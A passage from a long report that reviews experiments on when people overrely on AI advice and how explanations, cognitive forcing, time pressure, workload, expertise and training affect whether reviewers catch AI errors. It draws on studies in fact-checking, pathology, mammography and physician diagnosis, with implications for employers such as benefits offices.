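| Chen and colleagues, tutors | None | 79.4% | 66.0% | 13.4 |
| | Written reasons | 84.4% | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| | Highlighting | 79.8% | 65.4% | 14.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, lay people | None | 86.6% | 75.5% | 11.1 |
| | Written reasons | 88.5% | 79.7% | 8.8 |
| | Highlighting | 90.1% | 79.2% | 10.9 |
| Mishra and colleagues | None | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 |
| | Written reasons | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 |
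| Warren and colleagues | None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| | Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| | Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

None of the explanations changed the gap by more than about four points, and differences of that size could easily be noise. The gap varies far more between experiments. It is roughly three times as wide in the fact-checking study as in the other two, with or without an explanation. Part of the reason may be that participants could easily choose "do more research" without committing to a different answer. Another likely reason is that they could look at the evidence.

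### Explanations and the documents behind them

In Warren's study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In earlier studies where an AI gave links to outside sources, people clicked on them between 10% and 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues had put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, so participants could open one with a single click, without leaving that screen. The cost-benefit account of checking would predict this kind of difference, although the studies also differed in other ways.

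In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, because they could answer without it. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers asked instead whether to use its verdict, and allowed five minutes per claim. There were only three of these early sessions, but an employer might see the same thing. A reviewer with plenty of time and a short, readable file may do the work by hand, which is a good check but means the tool has saved no time.

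People who got written reasons read less of the evidence. Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time when they had no explanation, 57% when they had reasons for the verdict and 55% when they had reasons for the certainty. Those given reasons didn't accept detectably more wrong verdicts, possibly because the reasons quoted or summarised the documents, so the second document often added little.

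That saving would be welcome if it carried over to offices. But the two documents in the fact-checking experiment were the only evidence, and the AI had used both, so the experiment could not test whether people miss a document that the AI has overlooked. A referee who opens fewer files because the analysis reads well is less likely to find a document that the tool has overlooked, as happened in Nevada's tests.

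Warren and colleagues had no group without the documents, so it is also uncertain how much the documents themselves helped. Participants reported using the evidence more than anything else on the screen, but that is their own account of what influenced them. Those who trusted the AI more said they relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence, though both correlations were weak.

People can be persuaded by weak evidence. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when the AI listed sources, yet they opened those sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers in that study had vetted the sources for accuracy, but a list of inaccurate sources might have reassured people just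 as much.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before they settle on one. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three forcing designs with an ordinary display of advice and explanation. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the ordinary display, but participants liked them less. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

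This annoyance matters to employers because a reviewer faces the screen every working day, rather than for half an hour as in an experiment, and can get past it by typing the first answer that comes to mind.

The time this adds depends heavily on the task. Spillner's participants needed only seconds to form an opinion about a student, but a benefits referee has to read the file first. If that lengthens a review from ten minutes to thirty, the referee is back to twelve rulings a day instead of thirty-six. This form of forcing gives up most of the time the tool was meant to save, though a manager could reserve it for a sample of cases or for denials.

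People may also grow attached to an answer they have worked on. The longer Spillner's participants spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. Spillner and colleagues therefore ask whether recording an answer first reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. They can't tell from their data, because every participant in the analysis recorded an answer first.

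Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably most need a push to think.

A forced pause takes far fewer resources. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had lay people answer 30 science questions with an AI's help. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. For one group, whenever trust was above eight, the screen stayed locked for ten seconds after the AI's advice appeared. People in this group made fewer mistakes about when to rely on the AI at those moments and got more answers right.

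Another group saw a message that the AI was thinking, also for ten seconds, before the advice appeared. This delay didn't help. The two delays aren't strictly comparable, because this one came when trust was low, but the result suggests that waiting does little good before people have the advice to consider.

A ten-second pause adds six minutes over thirty-six cases. Ten seconds is long enough to reconsider a school science question but far too short to open a claimant's file. Mishra and colleagues had all their participants look at each car for at least twenty seconds, and the participants still followed about six in ten of the wrong assessments. Locking the screen makes reviewers wait, but they may not spend that time examining the case.

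### Reasons to doubt the output

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested explanations that argue against the AI's own answer. When a participant's trust was above eight, the screen showed one or two reasons why the recommendation might be wrong, such as another diagnosis that could fit the symptoms. They tested this with people answering science questions and with doctors diagnosing invented patients. Without any such intervention, the doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

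At these moments of high trust, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and on how well the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. People also seem to have got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the rate of accepting wrong answers and the rate of rejecting right ones, added together, fell by 19% to 36%. The AI raised doubts about its right answers too, so if people had only become more suspicious of everything, they would have accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, and the sum should have stayed about the same.

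Counter-explanations helped less when participants saw them for every case. With counter-explanations every time, lay people working with an overconfident AI did worse at high trust than those who got none. Srinivasan and Thomason think people may stop reading the counter-explanations closely once they become routine. Similarly, ordinary supporting explanations reduced underreliance when people saw them only at moments of low trust, but lowered the doctors' accuracy when they appeared every time. Some of the benefit at low trust may have come from a fifteen-second lock that accompanied these supporting explanations.

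An office would struggle to copy this arrangement. Its software would have to track how much each reviewer trusts it at a given moment, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict that accurately from people's behaviour. Reviewers also rarely learn the right answer after a case. The study's groups were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each. Still, its results are the best evidence among the recent experiments that a written explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong.

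In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different styles of one-sided explanation changed how often people followed an AI's predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The difference between how often people followed right and wrong predictions was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. People also responded much more slowly when given the most persuasive style, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

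Reading an explanation closely won't necessarily protect people from being misled. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and convincing while misrepresenting how the model reached its output. A reader can notice when such an explanation contradicts itself, but needs outside evidence to check whether it is true of the case. Some of Warren's participants checked by comparing the explanation with the documents. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

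Explanations expose errors most reliably when they make a specific claim that the reader can test quickly, as the highlighted path in the mazes does. Leaving out part of the solution can make people think, but *AI Watchdog* reports that complete solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers more than partial ones did, possibly because complete solutions are easier to test.

A referee reviewing a draft benefits ruling can check the sentence "the claimant resigned on 3 March, in the email on page 12" within a minute. "The record as a whole supports denial" may sound just as authoritative, but the referee would have to read the whole record to test it. Page references also would not reveal a document that the tool had missed. To find one, the referee would need a list of everything in the file, with the documents the draft relied on marked. None of these experiments tested such a list.

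## Experiments on time pressure and workload

In most of the experiments on explanations, people chose how long to take. To measure the effect of extra time, researchers have to set it themselves, and most have set a time limit for each case, which creates time pressure. A person can have a heavy workload without time pressure, such as a clinician who has eight prescriptions to check and a phone that keeps ringing, but no deadline. Employers often impose both at once, but experiments can separate them, and there is much less evidence on workload than on time pressure.

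### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had 47 people predict whether students would pass or fail a class. After 15 practice cases with the right answers, each person judged 36 students while seeing an AI's prediction for each one. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in randomly ordered blocks, and couldn't move on until the time was up. The AI gave no explanations.

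In eight of the cases, the researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction about a student whom someone with a little practice could judge correctly. People rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other 28 predictions whatever the time limit. So extra time, even without an explanation, can help people reject bad advice while still accepting good advice. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The extra 15 seconds could plausibly have raised the rejection rate by about 2 to 27 percentage points.

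But the accuracy figures that Rastogi and colleagues report imply that the AI was also wrong in seven of the other 28 predictions, where the researchers had not planted errors. Even if participants had disagreed with the AI only on these seven, they would have caught only about 40% of them. The extra seconds seem to have helped mostly with mistakes that participants already knew enough to recognise.

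### Prescribing for aliens against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) used a longer task and milder time pressure. Participants played doctors choosing one medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, for example that migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers. Two medicines could be correct, but the one that treated more of the symptoms earned a full mark and the other earned half.

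An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70. The explanation for each recommendation named an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, and participants could check this symptom against the rules.

One group worked without AI, a second saw its advice before answering, and a third had to answer before seeing the advice, a form of cognitive forcing. For a fourth group, the software randomly picked one of these three arrangements for each alien. When the timer was on, the screen counted down the time left overall and a recommended 60 seconds per alien. Participants could keep working on an alien after its countdown reached zero, when the digits turned red and went negative, so the timer worked more like a manager's target than a deadline.

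In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts with the timer alternately on and off. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with the timer either on throughout or never shown. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the timer, then the figure with it. Overreliance here means the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted, a broader measure than usual.

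| | Seconds per alien | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| No AI | 63 → 41 | 0.58 → 0.59 | |
| Advice first | 48 → 39 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 51% → 56% |
| Own answer first | 65 → 56 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 37% → 42% |
| Mixed | 61 → 44 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 59% → 65% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
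| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 50% → 44% |

Swaroop and colleagues predicted that people who saw the advice first would overrely on it more under time pressure. In the first experiment, overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In the second, it rose significantly, from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008).

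The 18-point rise in overreliance barely affected the average score, and the three groups with AI still scored about the same as one another. The rise affected only about 7 aliens in 100, because the other recommendations were either the best available or ones that people would have treated the same way regardless. Participants still earned half a mark on about half of those 7. A manager who tracked only accuracy and output would see accuracy fall by 3 points and the number of completed cases nearly double.

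Out of 100 aliens, 40 come with a wrong or second-best recommendation. At the average speeds in the second experiment, people who saw the advice first and had no timer would need a little over two hours for all 100 and would accept about 16 of those 40. With the timer, they would need 68 minutes and accept about 24. People who had to answer before seeing the advice would need 92 minutes under the timer and accept about 18. Answering first significantly reduced overreliance only when the timer was on, so requiring it may help most in offices that feel they have the least time for it.

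Some of the extra deference was probably sensible, because the timer cut the score of people working alone from 0.66 to 0.51, well below the AI's 0.70. In the cost-benefit formula for checking, a timer raises the value of each minute and may also make a check less likely to catch an error. Even so, hurried people who defer more to the AI let more errors through.

How much a person overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes predicted how much they did so in the last ten. Swaroop and colleagues found that, in the mixed group under time pressure, people prone to overreliance scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. People less prone to it did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory and split participants into small groups, so it supports running a trial more than it supports deciding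 which staff should have to answer first.

### After the timer is gone

The first experiment may have understated the effect of time pressure because the timer kept affecting people after it was gone. Those who began without a timer worked more slowly in that first shift than in their later untimed shift, which followed a timed one. Swaroop and colleagues think that people learned to work quickly and then kept doing so. If so, the "untimed" averages include many people who were still hurrying.

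People also get faster with practice, which could explain part of this but doesn't easily explain the difference between the two experiments. With the advice first and no timer, people averaged 48 seconds per alien in the first experiment, where everyone worked with the timer at some point, and 76 seconds in the second, where that group never did. Both groups had 20 minutes on the task. The short shifts in the first experiment might also have hurried people, so the timer may not account for the whole gap.

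If the same thing happens at work, an employer who sets tight targets to clear a backlog can't assume that staff will check carefully again when the targets are relaxed. But a five-minute shift of puzzles is very different from several months in a benefits office, and Swaroop and colleagues didn't test how long the habit lasts or what would end it.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most reviewers know their field, unlike people solving puzzles about aliens. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a routine task on which pathologists often disagree. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, a bar counted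 down ten seconds, and the image blurred after three quarters of that time. Experts could still enter an estimate after that.

The researchers measured how far each expert's second estimate moved from the first towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (matching the AI's estimate). Across 560 assessments, the average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005 in a one-tailed test, which can detect a change in only one direction, and about 0.01 in the more usual two-tailed test).

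The difference is also small. If an expert's own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, a score of 0.49 puts the final estimate at 49.8% and a score of 0.55 puts it at 51%. The measure counts any move towards the AI, right or wrong, so a higher score shows more reliance but not necessarily more overreliance. The experts were almost exactly as confident with the countdown as without it, at 3.63 and 3.65 on a five-point scale, so if a supervisor had asked whether the clock was affecting their judgement, they might well have said no.

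Under time pressure, the link between how close the AI was to an expert's first estimate and how closely the expert followed it was somewhat weaker. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make experts more inclined to accept wrong advice that matched their own mistakes. They suggest that hurried experts follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them, which would fit the overall rise in reliance. However, they analysed the hurried and unhurried judgements separately and didn't test whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

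### Which part of the review gets hurried

A shortage of time may have different effects at different stages of a review. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues studied people who answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Giving people less time for the first answer didn't consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the recommendation usually made them rely on it less.

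This looks like the opposite of what happened when the advice came first, but both results make sense if hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have, whether the AI's or their own. An employer who has staff record their own answer and then gives them only a few seconds to compare it with the AI's might therefore replace overreliance with underreliance. Swaroop and colleagues couldn't check this in their data because their timer covered both stages.

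### Does more time make explanations more useful?

These results don't show whether explanations work better when people have time, because neither study included people who got the AI's advice without an explanation. Every recommendation about an alien came with one, and so did every AI estimate in the pathology study, where the screen marked the detected cells with coloured dots and showed a typical example of each kind.

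In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) varied both the explanation and the time limit. Their 302 participants judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the verdict, a second also saw highlighted words, and a third also got written reasons from ChatGPT. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the ordinary condition, each right answer earned a bonus of 50 cents. In the payment condition, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, people earned the bonus only if they finished within 30 seconds.

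Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to right advice, and how often people who were right at first resisted wrong advice. In the ordinary condition, written reasons improved both. The time limit cancelled this benefit by significantly lowering both measures in the group with written reasons. Highlighting did not help in the ordinary condition, and both measures were lower still under the time limit. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

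Haduong and Smith never directly tested whether the time limit hurt people who had written reasons more than people who didn't. Written reasons appeared to help only people who had time, as both the strong and weak forms of the claim predict, but a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another can come from nearly identical changes. In the payment condition, for example, the threat of a penalty lowered resistance to wrong advice by 8% among people with written reasons, which was significant, and by 6% among people with no reasons, which wasn't.

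It is also unclear whether people were short of time or just felt hurried. Without the 30-second limit, they took about 30 seconds per review, but with it they took only 20. In the payment condition, people spent 40% longer than usual on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, although the paper also gives the same average time for both conditions, so these increases may be overstated. Those given written explanations nevertheless became worse at resisting wrong advice. If extra time made the explanations useful, they should have done at least as well as before. An employer who gave reviewers more time but penalised their mistakes might see the same result.

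Other features of the experiment make it a weak guide to how workers review AI outputs in practice. People were right only about 52% of the time before they saw the advice, so they had almost no skill at the task. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Haduong and Smith produced the written reasons by giving ChatGPT the verdict and asking it to justify it, and it could have justified the opposite verdict just as readily. Such reasons seem unlikely to help anyone tell right advice from wrong, even with unlimited time. An appendix also lists identical accuracies for all three groups, although the main text reports that written reasons raised accuracy significantly. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the results harder to check. The experiment has the right design for testing the claim and gives it tentative support, but a repeat with skilled people and reasons they could verify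 might easily overturn the result.

The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues has almost the same design. Its 479 participants again predicted students' results, but this time could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, such as weekly hours of study. Some participants got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and some of these were also told whether the confidence was low or high. The table shows how participants did when the AI had low confidence and was wrong.

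| Group | Right answers |
|---|---|
| AI advice, 17.5 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| AI advice, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI advice, 25 seconds, confidence shown | 43.8% |
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference, but people did better when they had extra time and were also warned that the AI was unsure. They may have needed both, or the warning may have caused the whole improvement, since no group got the warning without the extra time. The experiment also compared 25 seconds with 17.5, a difference only half as large as the range in the first experiment, so it could have missed a modest benefit from time alone.

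The people who worked without AI also had 25 seconds and did far better on these cases. Seeing the wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and having time to think didn't prevent this. Over all the cases, every group, including the people without AI, got between 61% and 62% right. The extra time and the warning made no detectable difference to the overall result, whatever their effect on the AI's least certain mistakes.

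### Harder cases and interruptions

Countdown timers are easy to program, but few reviewers work with one for each case. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel time pressure from the number of specimens they have to get through. An employer might therefore hope to improve checking by giving reviewers fewer or simpler cases and protecting them from interruptions.

In their electronic prescribing experiment with medical students, Lyell and colleagues tested two parts of this idea, complexity and interruptions, without a time limit and found no significant effect of either. Simple scenarios had three drugs to prescribe and six pieces of information that might matter, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex ones had eight drugs and 17 pieces of information. A third set was simple, but a question interrupted the students while they were looking something up in the drug reference.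 To continue, they had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose. The table shows how often the students made each kind of mistake.

| Scenario | Missed a dangerous prescription, no alert system | Missed it when the alert system did too | Left out a safe drug after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
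| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

The last two columns stay level or fall slightly from the first row to the others, whereas they should rise if a heavier workload increased automation bias. Lyell and colleagues also cite an earlier study of general practitioners in which harder cases did not make doctors follow wrong advice more often. These results count against the idea that reviewers accept bad outputs mainly because their cases are too complicated or their day too fragmented.

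The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues provides limited evidence about workload. They suspect that their simple and complex scenarios were too similar, because students without alerts missed about as many dangerous prescriptions in both. The interruptions may also have been too mild, since the half-finished order was still on the screen when students returned to it. Lyell and colleagues report that other researchers found performance got worse with complexity when people monitored a system for faults. The complex version of that task required people to remember the safe range for each reading, while the simple version marked it on a gauge. The prescribing experiment also could not detect fatigue, because nobody worked through a hundred cases in a day.

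Even with three drugs to prescribe, no interruptions and no deadline, students missed 79% of the dangerous prescriptions that the system had failed to flag. This result, in the first row, may matter more to employers than the comparison between rows, because cutting reviewers' workload to that level would not have been enough to make them check well.

Nearly all the students opened the drug reference when the alerts were faulty. The interruption appeared only when a student opened the reference, and it appeared for 116 of the 120. Yet about 60% of them still left out the safe drug. Some may have looked up the wrong drug, and others may have read the right entry without noticing that it contradicted the alert. A lighter caseload wouldn't obviously solve either problem.

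### Mental load that people don't notice

An AI system can also add to the workload it is meant to reduce, because the reviewer has to judge its output as well as the case. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured this with 20 computer science students who read short programs, either alone or with Google's Gemini chatbot open on a second screen. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task demands more attention, so the delay measures mental load throughout the task.

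Students' reaction times were 11.2% longer with the AI chatbot than without it. They then answered questions about each program with the chatbot closed, and their reactions were still 6.9% slower if they had used it beforehand. But they didn't rate the work as significantly more or less demanding, and their quiz scores were nearly the same either way, averaging 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4. Many of the scores were perfect, so the quiz may have been too easy to show a benefit from the AI.

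White and colleagues didn't plant errors in the chatbot's answers, so they can't tell whether the extra load made anyone more likely to accept a wrong one. Several students reported that they had checked the AI's explanations against their own reading when the code was complex and had trusted them when it looked simple. Some said they had mostly read the chatbot's output instead of the code. Part of the extra load may also have come from composing questions to a chatbot, which a referee with a finished draft on the screen wouldn't have to do. (The researchers left out the moments when students were typing, but not the time they spent thinking about what to ask.)

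A reviewer's own sense of having enough time and attention is weak evidence that they do, though employers usually check for overload by asking reviewers. The students didn't report the additional load that showed up in their reaction times, and the pathologists felt as sure of their estimates with a countdown as without one. An employer would learn more by planting a few known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches at different caseloads.

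## Experiments on training, expertise and employers' priorities

Medical students who had three drugs to prescribe and no deadline still missed most of the dangerous prescriptions that their alert system failed to flag. An employer might conclude from this that reviewers need training more than time. But "training" can mean four different things, and researchers have studied some of them much more than others.

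General AI literacy covers how AI systems work, what kinds of mistakes they make and how to question their answers. A course may be a single introductory lecture, like the one for second-year medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), or take several days. Instruction on one system's limits might teach Nevada's benefits referees, for example, that their tool has cited the wrong state law and overlooked documents. Practice with failures means working on cases where the system is wrong and then finding out what the mistake was. Professional expertise is knowledge of the work itself, such as the unemployment law a referee needs with or without AI.

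In the cost-benefit formula for checking, AI literacy and instruction on a system's limits mainly change a reviewer's estimate of p, the chance that the AI is wrong. Expertise raises d, the chance that a check catches the error, and probably makes checks faster. A reviewer who has learned only that AI makes mistakes might therefore check more often without getting better at finding them.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

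The clearest experiment on expertise is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

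When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right, so a manager who looked only at routine accuracy would hardly notice its benefit. If the AI were wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, these rates imply that an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 10 of the 50 correctly and a very experienced one about 23.

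Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real clinics, because no patient's care depended on the readings and deployed systems make far fewer errors. The 80% is also accuracy with good AI advice, not accuracy without AI. Someone who would rate 60% of the images correctly alone might score 80% with good advice and 20% with bad advice, so the bad advice would have lowered their accuracy by 40 points, not 60.

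A smaller study in the same review did compare readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, even though they had the skill to find most of these cancers unaided. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set of cases with AI errors.

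Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors still in training. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented cases, described only in text, along with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had one version with a sound estimate and one with an estimate at least 33 percentage points off, and each resident saw one version at random.

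The table shows how often the readers in both experiments were right. For the radiologists this means the right BI-RADS category, and for the residents it means the right next step, such as a biopsy.

| Readers | Right with good advice | Right with wrong advice | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
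| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Residents, years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Residents, years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

Wrong estimates hurt early-stage residents' decisions most when the patient had cancer. In these cases, they chose the right next step 92% of the time (23 of 25 decisions) with a sound estimate and 48% of the time (12 of 25) with a wrong one. The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate out of five. The advanced group gave sound estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while the early-stage group's medians were 4 and 3. Early-stage residents apparently had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often made the wrong decision anyway.

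Surprisingly, fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted wrong advice much better than very experienced radiologists did. The residents' task may have been easier, because the text already described what was on the scan and the wrong estimates were far off. About half of the estimates they saw were wrong, which could have made them suspicious, whereas the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row. The ten advanced residents may also have done unusually well by chance.

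The study can't show that a breast-imaging rotation protects people, because the advanced residents also had more years of general training. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues doubt that training level is a sufficient safeguard, and note that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss correct alerts that conflict with their first impression. If experts reject more AI outputs of every kind, they catch more errors but also rely too little on correct outputs.

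The medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others do. It also describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without advice. Across these experiments, expertise generally reduces overreliance, but the effect varies too much for an employer to assume that experienced staff will catch most errors.

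Expertise may also fade with use of the AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI detection, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. Bainbridge's account of lost practice would predict this drop, but the researchers didn't assign the AI at random, and the patients or the season could explain some of the change.

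### Twenty hours of AI literacy

Expertise takes years to acquire, so employers are more likely to offer a course on AI. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had probably received more AI training than most reviewers will.

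In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Three doctors then graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who was in which group.

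Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation because they include the three patients for whom both groups got the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among physicians who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

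The trial shows that people with 20 hours of AI training can still follow wrong advice, even when they have an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and are free to ignore the AI. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost more than the 14 points that the trained physicians lost on average, or the same number. They might also have lost fewer, if the course made physicians more comfortable with ChatGPT and so more willing to rely on it.

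Sánchez likewise concludes that the trial neither measures the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also lacks the needed comparison, because all 60 participants had received AI training. A benefits referee could do forty half-hour reviews in 20 hours. An employer giving up that much review capacity would want to know which of the three possibilities is true.

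A course could also be worthwhile because it helps people use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A course could plausibly help with both problems, but the trial didn't test any training. An employer who measured only how many wrong outputs staff rejected after training would miss any improvement in their use of correct outputs, and would also miss the harm if they had become suspicious of everything.

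An experiment that Sánchez cites gives another reason to expect only modest gains from lessons about AI. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people follow bad advice whatever its source, knowing how language models work addresses only part of the problem.

### Telling people when one system fails

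Most of the medical students in Lyell's study followed false alerts despite a warning, but the warning gave no details about when or how the system failed.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested the effect of more specific information on 72 physicians with AI training. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each accuracy score was the average of ratings from three other language models. Physicians who got this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

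The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the ratings of individual recommendations, but the ratings seem more likely to have helped. Reviewers can use a red light to identify which case to check, while a general figure only helps them decide how often to check. If ChatGPT did well on the standard test, the general figure could even have made physicians less careful with the recommendations, half of which were wrong.

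The traffic light may also work less well in practice. Researchers had inserted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a language model makes its own mistake, another model trained on similar material could easily make the same one. A reviewer who had learned to check only the red cases would then be more likely to miss it than one with no traffic light.

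After describing the mammography experiment, the EDPS suggests showing the AI's confidence and training radiologists in a tool's strengths and limits. Both ideas are reasonable, but Dratsch and colleagues didn't test them, so their experiment doesn't show whether either would reduce the problem they found.

### Practice with failures

Reviewers might take a system's limits more seriously after seeing it fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Only some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

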